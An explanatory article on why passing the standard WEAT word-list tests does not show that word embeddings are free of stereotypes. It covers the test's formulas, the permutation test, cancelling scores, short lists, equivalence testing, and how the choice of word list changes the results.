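# Why passing a standard word-list test does not show that stereotypes have been removed from word embeddings

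## What is a bias specification?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so *dog* ends up near *cat*. The vectors also reflect social patterns in the text. If the text mentions men in connection with careers more often than it does women, men's names will tend to lie nearer to *salary* than women's names do. Since about 2016, researchers have looked for such patterns with four word lists. Two lists name the things they want to compare, often social groups, and the other two contain words that may go more with one of those things than with the other. Together, the four lists make up a bias specification.

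Many researchers reuse published word lists instead of writing their own, especially ten specifications from 2017 that have become standard. A developer who runs one of the ten on an embedding and finds no significant association has learned something about the words on those lists, but has not shown that the embedding is free of stereotypes, much less that a hiring tool or search engine using it is.

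### Words as vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) applied the ten specifications to vectors from GloVe, a widely used embedding algorithm. GloVe counts how often words occur within a ten-word window of one another, then compresses the counts into a vector for each word. GloVe's developers had run it on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), producing a table of 2.2 million distinct tokens with 300 numbers for each. Researchers use "embedding" to mean either one word's vector or the whole table.

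A single one of the 300 numbers has no obvious meaning. The information lies in how the vectors stand to one another, and the usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

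The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of the matching coordinates add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on the angle between them.

### From reaction times to cosines

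The test's design comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychology test that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words as fast as they can while two categories share a response. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists interpret the difference in reaction time as a measure of how strongly a person associates the categories. The flower and insect test had 32 participants and gave an effect size of 1.35, where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

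The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to word embeddings by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. If the names of flowers lie closer to pleasant words than the names of insects do, the embedding contains the association. The effect size for this comparison was 1.50 in GloVe. Caliskan and colleagues also looked for associations that the IAT had found involving race, gender, illness and age, and every one they tested was present in the vectors.

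The parallel between the IAT and the WEAT is loose, as Caliskan and colleagues stressed. IAT statistics describe people, whereas the "subjects" in a WEAT are words. The word vectors come from the pooled writing of many people who do not represent any one population, and they do not show how individual writers differ. The 1.50 for GloVe and the 1.35 for human participants therefore measure different things, and the higher number does not indicate a stronger association. Ambiguous words are also a problem. GloVe stores one vector for *Will*, whether the text meant a man's name or the verb, so the test compares sets of words rather than just two words.

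### Explicit and implicit specifications

A WEAT needs four word lists, which together form an explicit bias specification. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021), which presents the DebIE software platform for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings, writes this specification as $B_E = (T_1, T_2, A_1, A_2)$. The sets $T_1$ and $T_2$ hold the target terms, such as men's names and women's names, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the attribute terms, such as career words and family words. Explicit bias is a difference between the target sets in how strongly they are associated with the given attributes.

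An implicit specification keeps only the targets, $B_I = (T_1, T_2)$. Implicit bias means that the two sets are distinguishable in the embedding space. One way to check is to cluster the vectors into two groups and measure the fraction of words that land in the group matching their list. Accuracy near 0.5 means that the clustering found no separation between the lists, while accuracy near 1 means that it could sort the names by gender from the vectors alone. Dropping the attributes turns an explicit specification into an implicit one, but going the other way requires deciding which attributes matter.

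The terms "implicit" and "explicit" mean different things in psychology and in work on embeddings. Psychologists call the IAT implicit because they use it to measure attitudes that people do not report. WEAT is based on the IAT, but it measures what embedding researchers call *explicit* bias.

Papers also disagree on which lists to call targets. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020), a framework for comparing bias measures, reserves the word for social groups and uses "attributes" for traits, attitudes and occupations. Caliskan and colleagues use "targets" less strictly. When they test mathematics against the arts, the school subjects are the targets and the male and female terms are the attributes. The manual of sweater, a package for the statistical language R on R-universe, likewise gives occupations as an example of targets and gender words as attributes. *AraWEAT* (Lauscher,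 Takieddin and colleagues, 2020), a set of bias tests for Arabic, allows the comparison to run in either direction.

If the attributes are dropped from the mathematics and arts test published by Caliskan and colleagues, only a list of mathematics words and a list of arts words remain. Any decent embedding will separate *algebra* from *sculpture*, so high clustering accuracy on those two lists would not be a sign of gender bias.

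### The arithmetic

Later papers print several variants of the WEAT formulas. Those of Caliskan and colleagues are as follows, with the letters of the specification in place of their X, Y, A and B. The association of a single word $w$ with the attributes is its average cosine with the first attribute list minus its average cosine with the second:

$$s(w, A_1, A_2) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A_1} \cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A_2} \cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})$$

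The test statistic adds up these associations over each target list and takes the difference. With $s(w)$ as short for $s(w, A_1, A_2)$, the formula is

$$s(T_1,T_2,A_1,A_2) = \sum_{w \in T_1} s(w) - \sum_{w \in T_2} s(w)$$

The effect size, $d$, uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the associations over all target words:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w \in T_1} s(w) - \operatorname{mean}_{w \in T_2} s(w)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in T_1 \cup T_2}\, s(w)}$$

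In a toy example with invented cosines, the targets are two men's names and two women's names, and the attributes are two career words (*salary*, *office*) and two family words (*home*, *family*).

| | salary | office | home | family | Association with career over family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
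| Amy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 |
| Joan | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |

The men's associations add up to 0.30 and the women's to −0.20, so the test statistic is 0.50. The means are 0.15 and −0.10, which differ by 0.25. The standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.155, and $d$ is 0.25/0.155, or 1.61.

The denominator is calculated over all the target words together, so a wide gap between the two sets increases the denominator as well as the numerator. As a result, $d$ cannot exceed 2 when the target lists are of equal length. Caliskan and colleagues found a $d$ of 1.81 in GloVe for men's and women's names with career and family words, which is close to the maximum.

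To decide whether such a difference could be chance, WEAT uses a permutation test. One pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the test statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is greater than the real one:

$$p = \Pr\nolimits_i\,[\,s(X_i, Y_i, A_1, A_2) > s(T_1, T_2, A_1, A_2)\,]$$

Here $(X_i, Y_i)$ runs over the splits. (Caliskan and colleagues write that they permute the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words.) An embedding passes the test when the result is not statistically significant, or when $d$ falls below a threshold the evaluator chose.

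Four names can be split six ways, giving statistics of 0.50, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.50. The real split has a statistic of 0.50 and no split exceeds it, so the formula gives a p-value of zero, which is clearly too low. May and colleagues (2019), in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, also count ties, and the real split always ties with itself. The p-value is then 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual 5% threshold. The toy embedding therefore passes the test for significant bias, although both men's names lean towards career, both women's names lean towards family, and $d$ is 1.61. No embedding could fail with two names a side, because 1/6 is the lowest possible p-value. Eight names a side allow 12,870 splits, which makes a very small p-value possible.

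May and colleagues learned from the replication files that Caliskan and colleagues had calculated their p-values by drawing 100,000 random splits, fitting a normal curve to the results and using the probability in its tail. This explains how 100,000 samples could produce p-values as small as 10⁻⁸. May and colleagues found that their own data did not always follow a normal curve, so they went back to counting splits.

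The toy case also shows that swapping targets and attributes changes $d$. With *salary* and *office* against *home* and *family* as targets, and the names as attributes, the same sixteen cosines give the same difference of means, 0.25. But the standard deviation is now taken over four different words and comes to 0.150, so $d$ rises to 1.67. The shift is small here but could be larger in other cases.

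Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because the formulas differ. Friedrich and colleagues use the name "effect size" for the undivided test statistic, which would be 0.50 in the toy case. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, take absolute values, which removes the sign that shows which group is closer to which attribute.

### The ten standard lists

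Caliskan and colleagues took their words from earlier psychological studies, choosing only IATs that concerned general social attitudes and used words rather than pictures. For tests 4 and 5, they took the names from a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name.

| Test | Targets | Attributes | Words in each target list | Words in each attribute list | $d$ in GloVe |
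|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 1 | Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 |
| WEAT 2 | Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 |
| WEAT 3 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 |
| WEAT 4 | European American / African American names (résumé study) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 |
| WEAT 5 | The same names as WEAT 4 | Pleasant / unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 8 | 1.28 |
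| WEAT 6 | Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 |
| WEAT 7 | Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 |
| WEAT 8 | Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 |
| WEAT 9 | Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 |
| WEAT 10 | Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 |

The lists are short, and their contents reflect where they came from. WEAT 6, which is often used in work on gender, consists of four lists of eight words. Its male names are John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill. The science list of WEAT 8 includes *Einstein* and *NASA*. For the race tests, Caliskan and colleagues had to drop African American names that were too rare in the web text, and they deleted the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists equal in length.

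### From demonstration to verdict

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to show that ordinary text contains human-like associations and that machine learning absorbs them, so a high score was evidence for their claim. The set includes a test on flowers and insects, WEAT 1, because nobody objects to its result, and an embedding that scored zero on it would be a worse model of English. Some associations also correspond to facts. In the same work, the gender association of 50 occupation words, measured with a related test, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. A WEAT score measures an association, whether it reflects prejudice or actual employment patterns.

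Researchers then began to use the test to judge whether an embedding was acceptable. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call the test's change from an indicator to a predictor of bias "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to sentences. In the WEFE framework, for example, Badilla and colleagues take zero as the ideal score and rank embeddings by their distance from it. The practice has lasted, and Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *WEFE*, report more than 42,000 downloads of the software library that grew out of the framework. WEAT is one of the library's six measures.

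Two embeddings in the 2020 ranking show that such a verdict can hold for one kind of bias and not another. The first was word2vec trained on Google News, and the second was the same embedding after a procedure meant to remove gender bias. The procedure lowered the overall WEAT score on the gender word lists from 0.90 to 0.16, which moved the embedding from last place among seven to first. On the ethnicity word lists, the score barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52.

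WEAT is an intrinsic measure, computed from the vectors alone. An extrinsic measure is based on the behaviour of a system that uses the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give the example of a hiring classifier that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. If it rejected 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men (invented figures), the extrinsic score would be a gap of ten percentage points. This gap is calculated without cosines, so experiments are needed to find out whether a low WEAT score goes with a small gap.

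DebIE offers a menu of all ten standard specifications and also lets users write their own. In the ethics section of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues warn that a user who picks a predefined gender specification should not assume that the platform will then remove all stereotypical gender associations. For example, a company that sorts job applications from nurses and engineers could run WEAT 6 and correct whatever bias it found, even though neither *nurse* nor *engineer* is on any of the test's four word lists. Friedrich and colleagues also point out that the gender specifications compare only male with female terms, which leaves out everyone who is neither. They hold the user responsible for making sure, in each use case, that the specification "matches the bias evaluation and debiasing intent".

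## What can a word-list test not see?

A standard list can omit relevant words, as WEAT 6 omits *nurse* and *engineer*. Even for the words on its lists, WEAT measures only a difference between averages, and very different arrangements of vectors can give the same difference.

### One equation in 300 dimensions

The length of a vector has no effect on its cosines, so one can first scale every vector to length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A word's association with the attributes then becomes

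$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A_1} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A_2} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{w}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_2) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_2$ are the averages of the two sets of attribute vectors, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the difference between them. The second step holds because multiplying $\mathbf{w}$ by each attribute vector and averaging the results gives the same number as multiplying $\mathbf{w}$ by the average attribute vector. The attribute words therefore affect the result only through the single vector $\mathbf{g}$, however many words there are.

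The targets collapse in the same way. If $\bar{\mathbf{t}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{t}}_2$ are the averages of the two target sets, the difference in the numerator of $d$ is

$$(\bar{\mathbf{t}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{t}}_2)\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues write the test in essentially this form in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018). A dot product of two non-zero vectors is zero exactly when they are perpendicular, so WEAT gives a difference of zero whenever the gap between the target averages is perpendicular to $\mathbf{g}$. In an embedding with 300 numbers per word, that condition is one equation in 300 unknowns, which leaves 299 independent directions in which the two groups can differ. Passing the test is even easier, because the difference only has to be small or non-significant.

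Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, the first running from family to career and the second from kindness to brilliance. Men's names average (0.1, 0.3) and women's names average (0.1, −0.3), so the gap between them is (0, 0.6). With career and family words as attributes, $\mathbf{g}$ might be (0.5, 0), and the WEAT difference is 0×0.5 + 0.6×0 = 0. With brilliance and kindness words, $\mathbf{g}$ might be (0, 0.5), and the difference is 0.30. So the embedding passes the career and family test even though it associates men with brilliance.

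In a real embedding, the directions for different stereotypes may overlap. If they do, a low score on one makes a low score on the other more likely. The formula does not guarantee any overlap, so researchers have to measure how much there is.

### Scores that cancel

A difference of zero doesn't mean that even the listed words are neutral. The following example uses invented scores. The targets are jobs that require a degree and jobs that do not, and the attributes are male and female terms. A positive score means the job is closer to the male terms.

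| Degree jobs ($T_1$) | Score | Other jobs ($T_2$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | +0.12 | cook | +0.02 |
| surgeon | +0.08 | cashier | −0.02 |
| nurse | −0.09 | clerk | +0.01 |
| midwife | −0.11 | baker | −0.01 |
| **Mean** | **0** | **Mean** | **0** |

The standard deviation of the eight scores is about 0.077, so $d$ is 0/0.077, or 0. The permutation test does not give a significant result either. Eight words split into two fours in 70 ways, and each split has a mirror image with the opposite sign, so at least half of the splits give a statistic of zero or more, and the p-value is at least 0.5. Yet the scores of *engineer* and *midwife* differ by 0.23, and a hiring tool that read the vectors one at a time could detect that difference. The word *receptionist* might have a score of −0.20, but it is on neither list, so its vector does not affect the result.

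Averaging the scores without their signs would expose the problem, because the average would be 0.10 for the degree jobs and 0.015 for the others. *PowerBench* (2026), an audit of how language models treat requests that would shift power, similarly reports an unsigned measure beside the signed one, because biases of opposite sign in different models cancel in a signed average.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that cancellation of this kind is always possible with $d$. They call a set of words unbiased only if every word in it is equally close to both attribute sets. A $d$ of zero does not establish this. Practically no real embedding could meet the standard, because two averages of measured cosines almost never agree exactly. Schröder and colleagues also point out that $d$ is undefined when every target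 word has the same score, including when every word is perfectly neutral, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

A lower effect size $d$ also does not necessarily mean a weaker stereotype. Schröder and colleagues compared stereotypically male and stereotypically female job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model. When they used a smaller selection of titles, the two groups' individual scores were further apart, but $d$ was lower.

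### Comparisons that the lists leave out

WEAT subtracts one target group's association from the other's, so any association the groups share cancels out. Suppose the names of two ethnic minorities both have an average cosine of 0.15 with pleasant words and 0.35 with unpleasant words. The difference is (0.15 − 0.35) − (0.15 − 0.35) = 0, although both groups are much closer to the unpleasant words. This shared association would show up only in a comparison with a third group or a set of neutral control words.

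Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) found a pattern like this by including control words in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*. They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, in vectors trained on Reddit posts. Gendered words such as *she* and *uncle* were about 0.6 from the stereotype words for either gender, but about 0.9 from the controls, which were neutral words and words for ordinary human activities. A test that compares only the two stereotype lists would find almost no difference, even though both lists are much closer to the gendered words than the controls are.

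Two separate tests can also miss a stereotype about people who belong to two groups at once. The following invented scores measure association with anger:

| | Black names | White names | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Men | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0** | **0** | |

Tests of gender and race each show no difference here, but Black women's names score 0.20 higher than white women's names. The stereotype of the angry Black woman is a real example of such a combination, and May, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a test for it in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They compared Black and white women's first names, using adjectives from the sociological literature on the stereotype and their antonyms as attributes. GloVe vectors gave an effect size of 1.10, significant at the 1% level, though not after a correction for the number of tests they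 ran. When they put the same words into simple sentences and averaged the vectors, the effect fell to 0.62 but remained significant after the correction. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) included 92 association tests, 21 of which concerned intersections, while none of the ten standard specifications does.

The two-list format is also why the gender specifications leave out non-binary people, since adding their names to either list would only blur the comparison. Swinger and colleagues generalise WEAT to any number of groups, which removes the mathematical obstacle. But their database of American first names records only male and female births, and they say it is unclear how well their method can detect bias against non-binary people.

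### Absence of evidence

A non-significant result on WEAT 6 does not show that the embedding contains no association between gender and career. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme *if* there were no association. Because the calculation assumes there is no association, it cannot also show that there is none. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, cites an estimate that around half of research papers mistakenly treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

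The mistake matters most when the lists are short. With eight names a side, the p-value can be as low as 1/12,870, or about 0.00008, but the test calculates it by regrouping the same sixteen scores, which adds no information about other names. If we treat the names as a random sample and use the standard approximation for comparing two means, $d$ has to reach about 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level. An embedding with a $d$ of 0.80, a large effect by convention, would pass. Under the same assumptions, the test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

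In one of their tests on InferSent, a system that turns sentences into vectors, May and colleagues found a large effect, with a size of 1.09, that was not significant at the 1% level. They conclude that WEAT and its extension to sentences "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence".

To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher has to start by assuming that a meaningful effect exists and then show that the data rule it out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides what size of effect would be too small to matter and sets a margin on either side of zero. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect at or above the upper margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an effect at or below the lower one. If both succeed, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies inside the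 margins. Under this procedure, sparse data make a clean verdict less likely instead of more likely.

Halsey gives an invented example comparing the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, with an equivalence margin of 10 beats per minute. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which many researchers would report as no difference. The two one-sided tests give p-values of 0.003 and 0.437. The data therefore rule out a difference of more than 10 beats per minute in one direction but not in the other, so the result is inconclusive.

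The result for the table of job titles would also be inconclusive if the evaluator had set the margin at 0.05. Its WEAT difference is exactly zero, but the ordinary formula for a 90% confidence interval gives a range from about −0.115 to +0.115, which extends beyond that margin.

Equivalence tests need more words than most standard lists contain. Lakens calculates that a test needs 28 observations in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.8 when the true effect is zero. Ruling out 0.5 takes 70 in each group, and ruling out 0.2 takes 429. WEAT 3 has 32 names a side, which is enough to rule out 0.8 but not 0.5. With eight words a side, the smallest effect the test could rule out is about 1.5 by his formula. He calculates effect size by dividing by the spread within the groups, whereas WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, so this is about 1.2 on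 WEAT's scale. Passing a test that can rule out only effects larger than that does little to show that a stereotype has been removed.

The meaning of the result also depends on the margin. *Relative Bias* (2025) applies equivalence testing to large language models and sets the margin as a multiple of the variation among a group of baseline models. A model within that margin is about as biased as the baseline models, which may be very biased. No choice of margin prevents opposite leanings from canceling out in the average. If the test used a thousand degree jobs instead of four, half leaning male and half leaning female, the average would be reliably close to zero and the embedding would pass the equivalence test.

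### A Bayesian reanalysis

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that the usual statistics create false confidence in positive results as well. WEAT averages the cosines for each word, then treats those averages as if they were the raw data, which hides how widely the individual cosines scatter. To illustrate this, they simulated a null model, an artificial data set without bias, with eight words on each list and every cosine distance drawn at random from the same normal distribution. One sample, chosen because it was unusual, had a $d$ of 1.27 and a p-value of about 0.01, although a plot of its distances showed only a few outliers. They report that 38% of samples across 10,000 simulations had a $d$ at least that extreme.

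That percentage is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. In a null model, every way of splitting the sixteen target words is equally likely, so the share of simulations with such a $d$ should be close to the permutation p-value, which they report as 0.0086 for the same effect size. Their plot of the simulated effect sizes also extends to 5, although $d$ cannot exceed 2. The single sample shows that a large $d$ can arise from noise, but the simulation is not good evidence that this happens often.

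Their alternative method, a hierarchical Bayesian model, does not depend on the 38%. It estimates an average distance for each word, such as *muslim* or *priest*, and an overall average for the whole list at the same time. The model keeps every cosine distance and sorts the attributes into four kinds: stereotypes of the word's own group, stereotypes of another group, neutral words, and words about people in general. It gives a range of plausible values for each average instead of a single score.

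The ranges were wide. In embeddings trained on Google News, web text and Reddit, words for a religion were not systematically closer to the stereotypes of that religion than to those of other religions. There was also no systematic difference for the mathematics and arts words of WEAT 7, though only the Reddit embeddings included most of them. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the short lists in common use seldom give strong reason to claim systematic bias, and they recommend longer ones. Wide ranges make it just as hard to claim that bias is absent, because a range that includes zero may also include an association large enough to matter.

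### Stereotypes that nobody listed

The blind spots described so far are possibilities that follow from the arithmetic. Two studies found many associations without relying on the standard lists.

Swinger and colleagues used an algorithm to generate the tests. It first sorts thousands of American first names into 12 clusters by their vectors, without information about race or gender. It then sorts 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations, and picks the three words in each category most strongly associated with each cluster of names. To find which associations are stronger than chance would produce, the algorithm randomly rotates the word vectors relative to the name vectors 10,000 times and repeats the selection each time. A correction then limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

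The algorithm found 235 significant associations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, 160 in fastText vectors and 442 in GloVe vectors. In the Google News vectors, a cluster of names whose bearers were 70% Hispanic was associated with *illegal immigrant*, *drug trafficking* and *deported*. None of the ten standard specifications uses Hispanic names as a target group, so a developer could run all ten without finding this association.

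An algorithm that searches so widely might find meaningless patterns, so Swinger and colleagues asked American crowd workers to match the word triples with the name clusters according to society's stereotypes. The workers chose among about eight clusters on average. For the top twelve tests in each embedding, their most common choice agreed with the algorithm 72% of the time for word2vec, 80% for fastText and 48% for GloVe, all far above chance. GloVe had the most associations, 442, but the lowest agreement, which suggests that some of them are not recognisable stereotypes.

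Some associations do not involve names. In the Google News vectors, *hostess* is closer to *volleyball* than to *cornerback*, an American football position, while *cab driver* is closer to *cornerback*. A job applicant's college sport could therefore stand in for gender or race even after an employer had deleted the name. Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such combinations in these vectors, and 99% matched the pattern predicted from the names.

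They also ran the algorithm on a version of the Google News vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias. The clusters with the most lopsided gender ratios produced far fewer significant associations than before, but a mostly Hispanic cluster was still associated with *undocumented* and *farmworkers*.

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, kept the groups fixed and used a larger vocabulary. He drew an axis between two groups, such as words for men and words for women, and checked whether positive and negative words fell towards different ends. His main list had 3,623 words, compared with WEAT's 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, and he repeated the analysis with 16 other lists in seven embeddings. Negative words tended to be associated with old age, plain looks, working-class or middle-class status, Muslims and conservatives,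 as well as with African American names. Earlier research had seldom looked for most of these associations. Of the 28 papers on bias in embeddings that Rozado found in April 2019, 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity, but none mentioned political or sexual orientation.

Rozado included the 50 WEAT words among his lists. They showed no association between sentiment and gender, whereas the other lists often linked positive words with the female end of the male-female axis. An embedding can therefore pass on the standard list even when a broader vocabulary shows a difference. But a larger list does not guarantee that a bias will show up. Rozado's own main list showed little bias against common nouns for African Americans, while many of the others showed a slight but consistent negative association.

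Rozado's results need careful interpretation because sentiment lists mark both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative, though the first invites sympathy and the second blame. He infers from the association between female terms and positive words that concern about bias against women is perhaps overstated. But female terms can be close to positive words and still be far from *engineer*, and he acknowledges that they are far from it in most embeddings.

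Swinger and colleagues argue that finding nothing in a search as broad as theirs is evidence for a lack of bias. It would be better evidence than a pass on one word list, but their algorithm would entirely miss a group whose names do not stand out in the vectors. No cluster of first names captured Asian Americans, even when they asked for many clusters, and a mostly Asian cluster appeared only when they switched to surnames.

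### What a significant result still establishes

These objections do little to weaken a positive finding. One well-supported example shows that an embedding contains a stereotype, but showing that it contains none would require ruling out every group and trait. Schröder and colleagues criticise $d$ but regard WEAT as suited to confirming that a particular stereotype exists. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) are more favourable. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, they reviewed the field for social psychologists and judged that embeddings yield "valid and reliable estimates of bias", including subtle biases that people may not express openly.

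Caliskan and colleagues, for example, found a $d$ of 1.81 for names with career and family words. Words outside the lists could not cancel that result, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap so close to the maximum. A developer who gets such a score has good reason to look into how the system treats women's careers. If a later version of the embedding scores 0.2 on the same lists, the developer can report that the average gap between the eight male and eight female names has narrowed relative to the spread among all sixteen. The developer would have to run other tests to find out whether stereotypes about nurses and engineers remain.

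## Would other words or another model change the verdict?

Researchers can represent women in a word list with first names, with *she* and *her*, or with *mother* and *daughter*. In several experiments, this choice made a large difference to the WEAT score, which it would not do if the score reflected how an embedding treats women in general. Running the same words through another model could also turn a fail into a pass.

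### Where word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Some of the papers combined several sources. Seven reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the texts they were studying, six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, and five used words the researchers chose themselves. A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or population statistics. For one paper, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

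Some of the lists had the stereotype built in. A list of words for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, and one for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*. A test with the domestic-work list would tend to link women with domestic work because two of the words on it refer to women.

To see how much the choice of list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained one set of vectors on 197,000 reviews of romances and another on 136,000 reviews of history and biography. They then measured how close six lists of female words, taken from five earlier papers, were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar would find either no significant difference between the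 genres or a large one. Part of this spread is unsurprising, because one of the "female" lists consisted of job titles such as *nanny* and *librarians*, but all six lists came from published work on gender.

A list can also be too weak to detect anything. Antoniak and Mimno drew an axis between the average vectors of two word lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and calculated how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05, partly because both included *Harris* and *Robinson*. A WEAT with those surnames as targets would show little difference in almost any embedding, so passing it would not show whether the embedding contained racial stereotypes.

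The code for *Bad Seeds* was not public, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote it from the paper's description and an email exchange with Antoniak. They reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation among female word lists. Antoniak and Mimno had also reported that a single axis captures the difference between two lists less well when the lists are more similar. In the reproduction, this was true of Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, but the trend was absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

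### One pair of words at a time

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 job titles in the Google News vectors using ten pairs of gendered words, one pair at a time. The pairs included *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *gal* and *guy*. One of their measures was the WEAT word association with only one word on each attribute list. For example, the score of *surgeon* might be its cosine similarity with *she* minus its cosine similarity with *he*.

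Whether a job title leaned male or female often depended on which word pair was used. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among the ten pairs with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.45, and only about a quarter of the job titles leaned the same way with every pair. Small changes in spelling had similar effects. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leaned male and *surgeons* leaned female. When the researchers capitalised *gal* and *guy*, kappa between the capitalised and lower-case pairs was only 0.03.

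A word with a score near zero can change direction after a tiny shift, but on average, 69% of the switches from one pair to another moved a job's score by at least one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues had estimated that standard deviation from about 48,000 common words.

The geometry explains much of this. Subtracting *he* from *she* gives one direction in the embedding, and subtracting *man* from *woman* gives another. Across the ten pairs, the average cosine between such directions was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The directions are much closer than random ones would be, but far enough apart that a job title can easily fall on the female side of one and the male side of another.

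The standard lists should give steadier results than any single pair, because they average several words on each side, which partly cancels out the quirks of words like *gal* or *Mary*. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much averaging helps.

### Word frequency

The words on a list may also differ in frequency. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that this alone can create a WEAT difference. Their proof covers GloVe and the most common version of word2vec, under simplifying assumptions. Both algorithms fit the dot products of vectors to statistics about which words occur together. WEAT uses cosines, which are dot products divided by the lengths of the vectors, and those lengths depend on word frequency.

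Suppose the vectors for *door* and *curtain* have length 1, and two attribute words of unequal frequency have vectors of length 2 and 4. If *door* is equally tied to both attributes in the text, it might have a dot product of 1 with each. Its cosines are then 0.5 and 0.25, which differ by 0.25. If *curtain* has a dot product of 0.4 with each, its cosines are 0.2 and 0.1, which differ by 0.1. WEAT therefore gives a difference of 0.15 between *door* and *curtain*, although each word is tied equally to both attributes.

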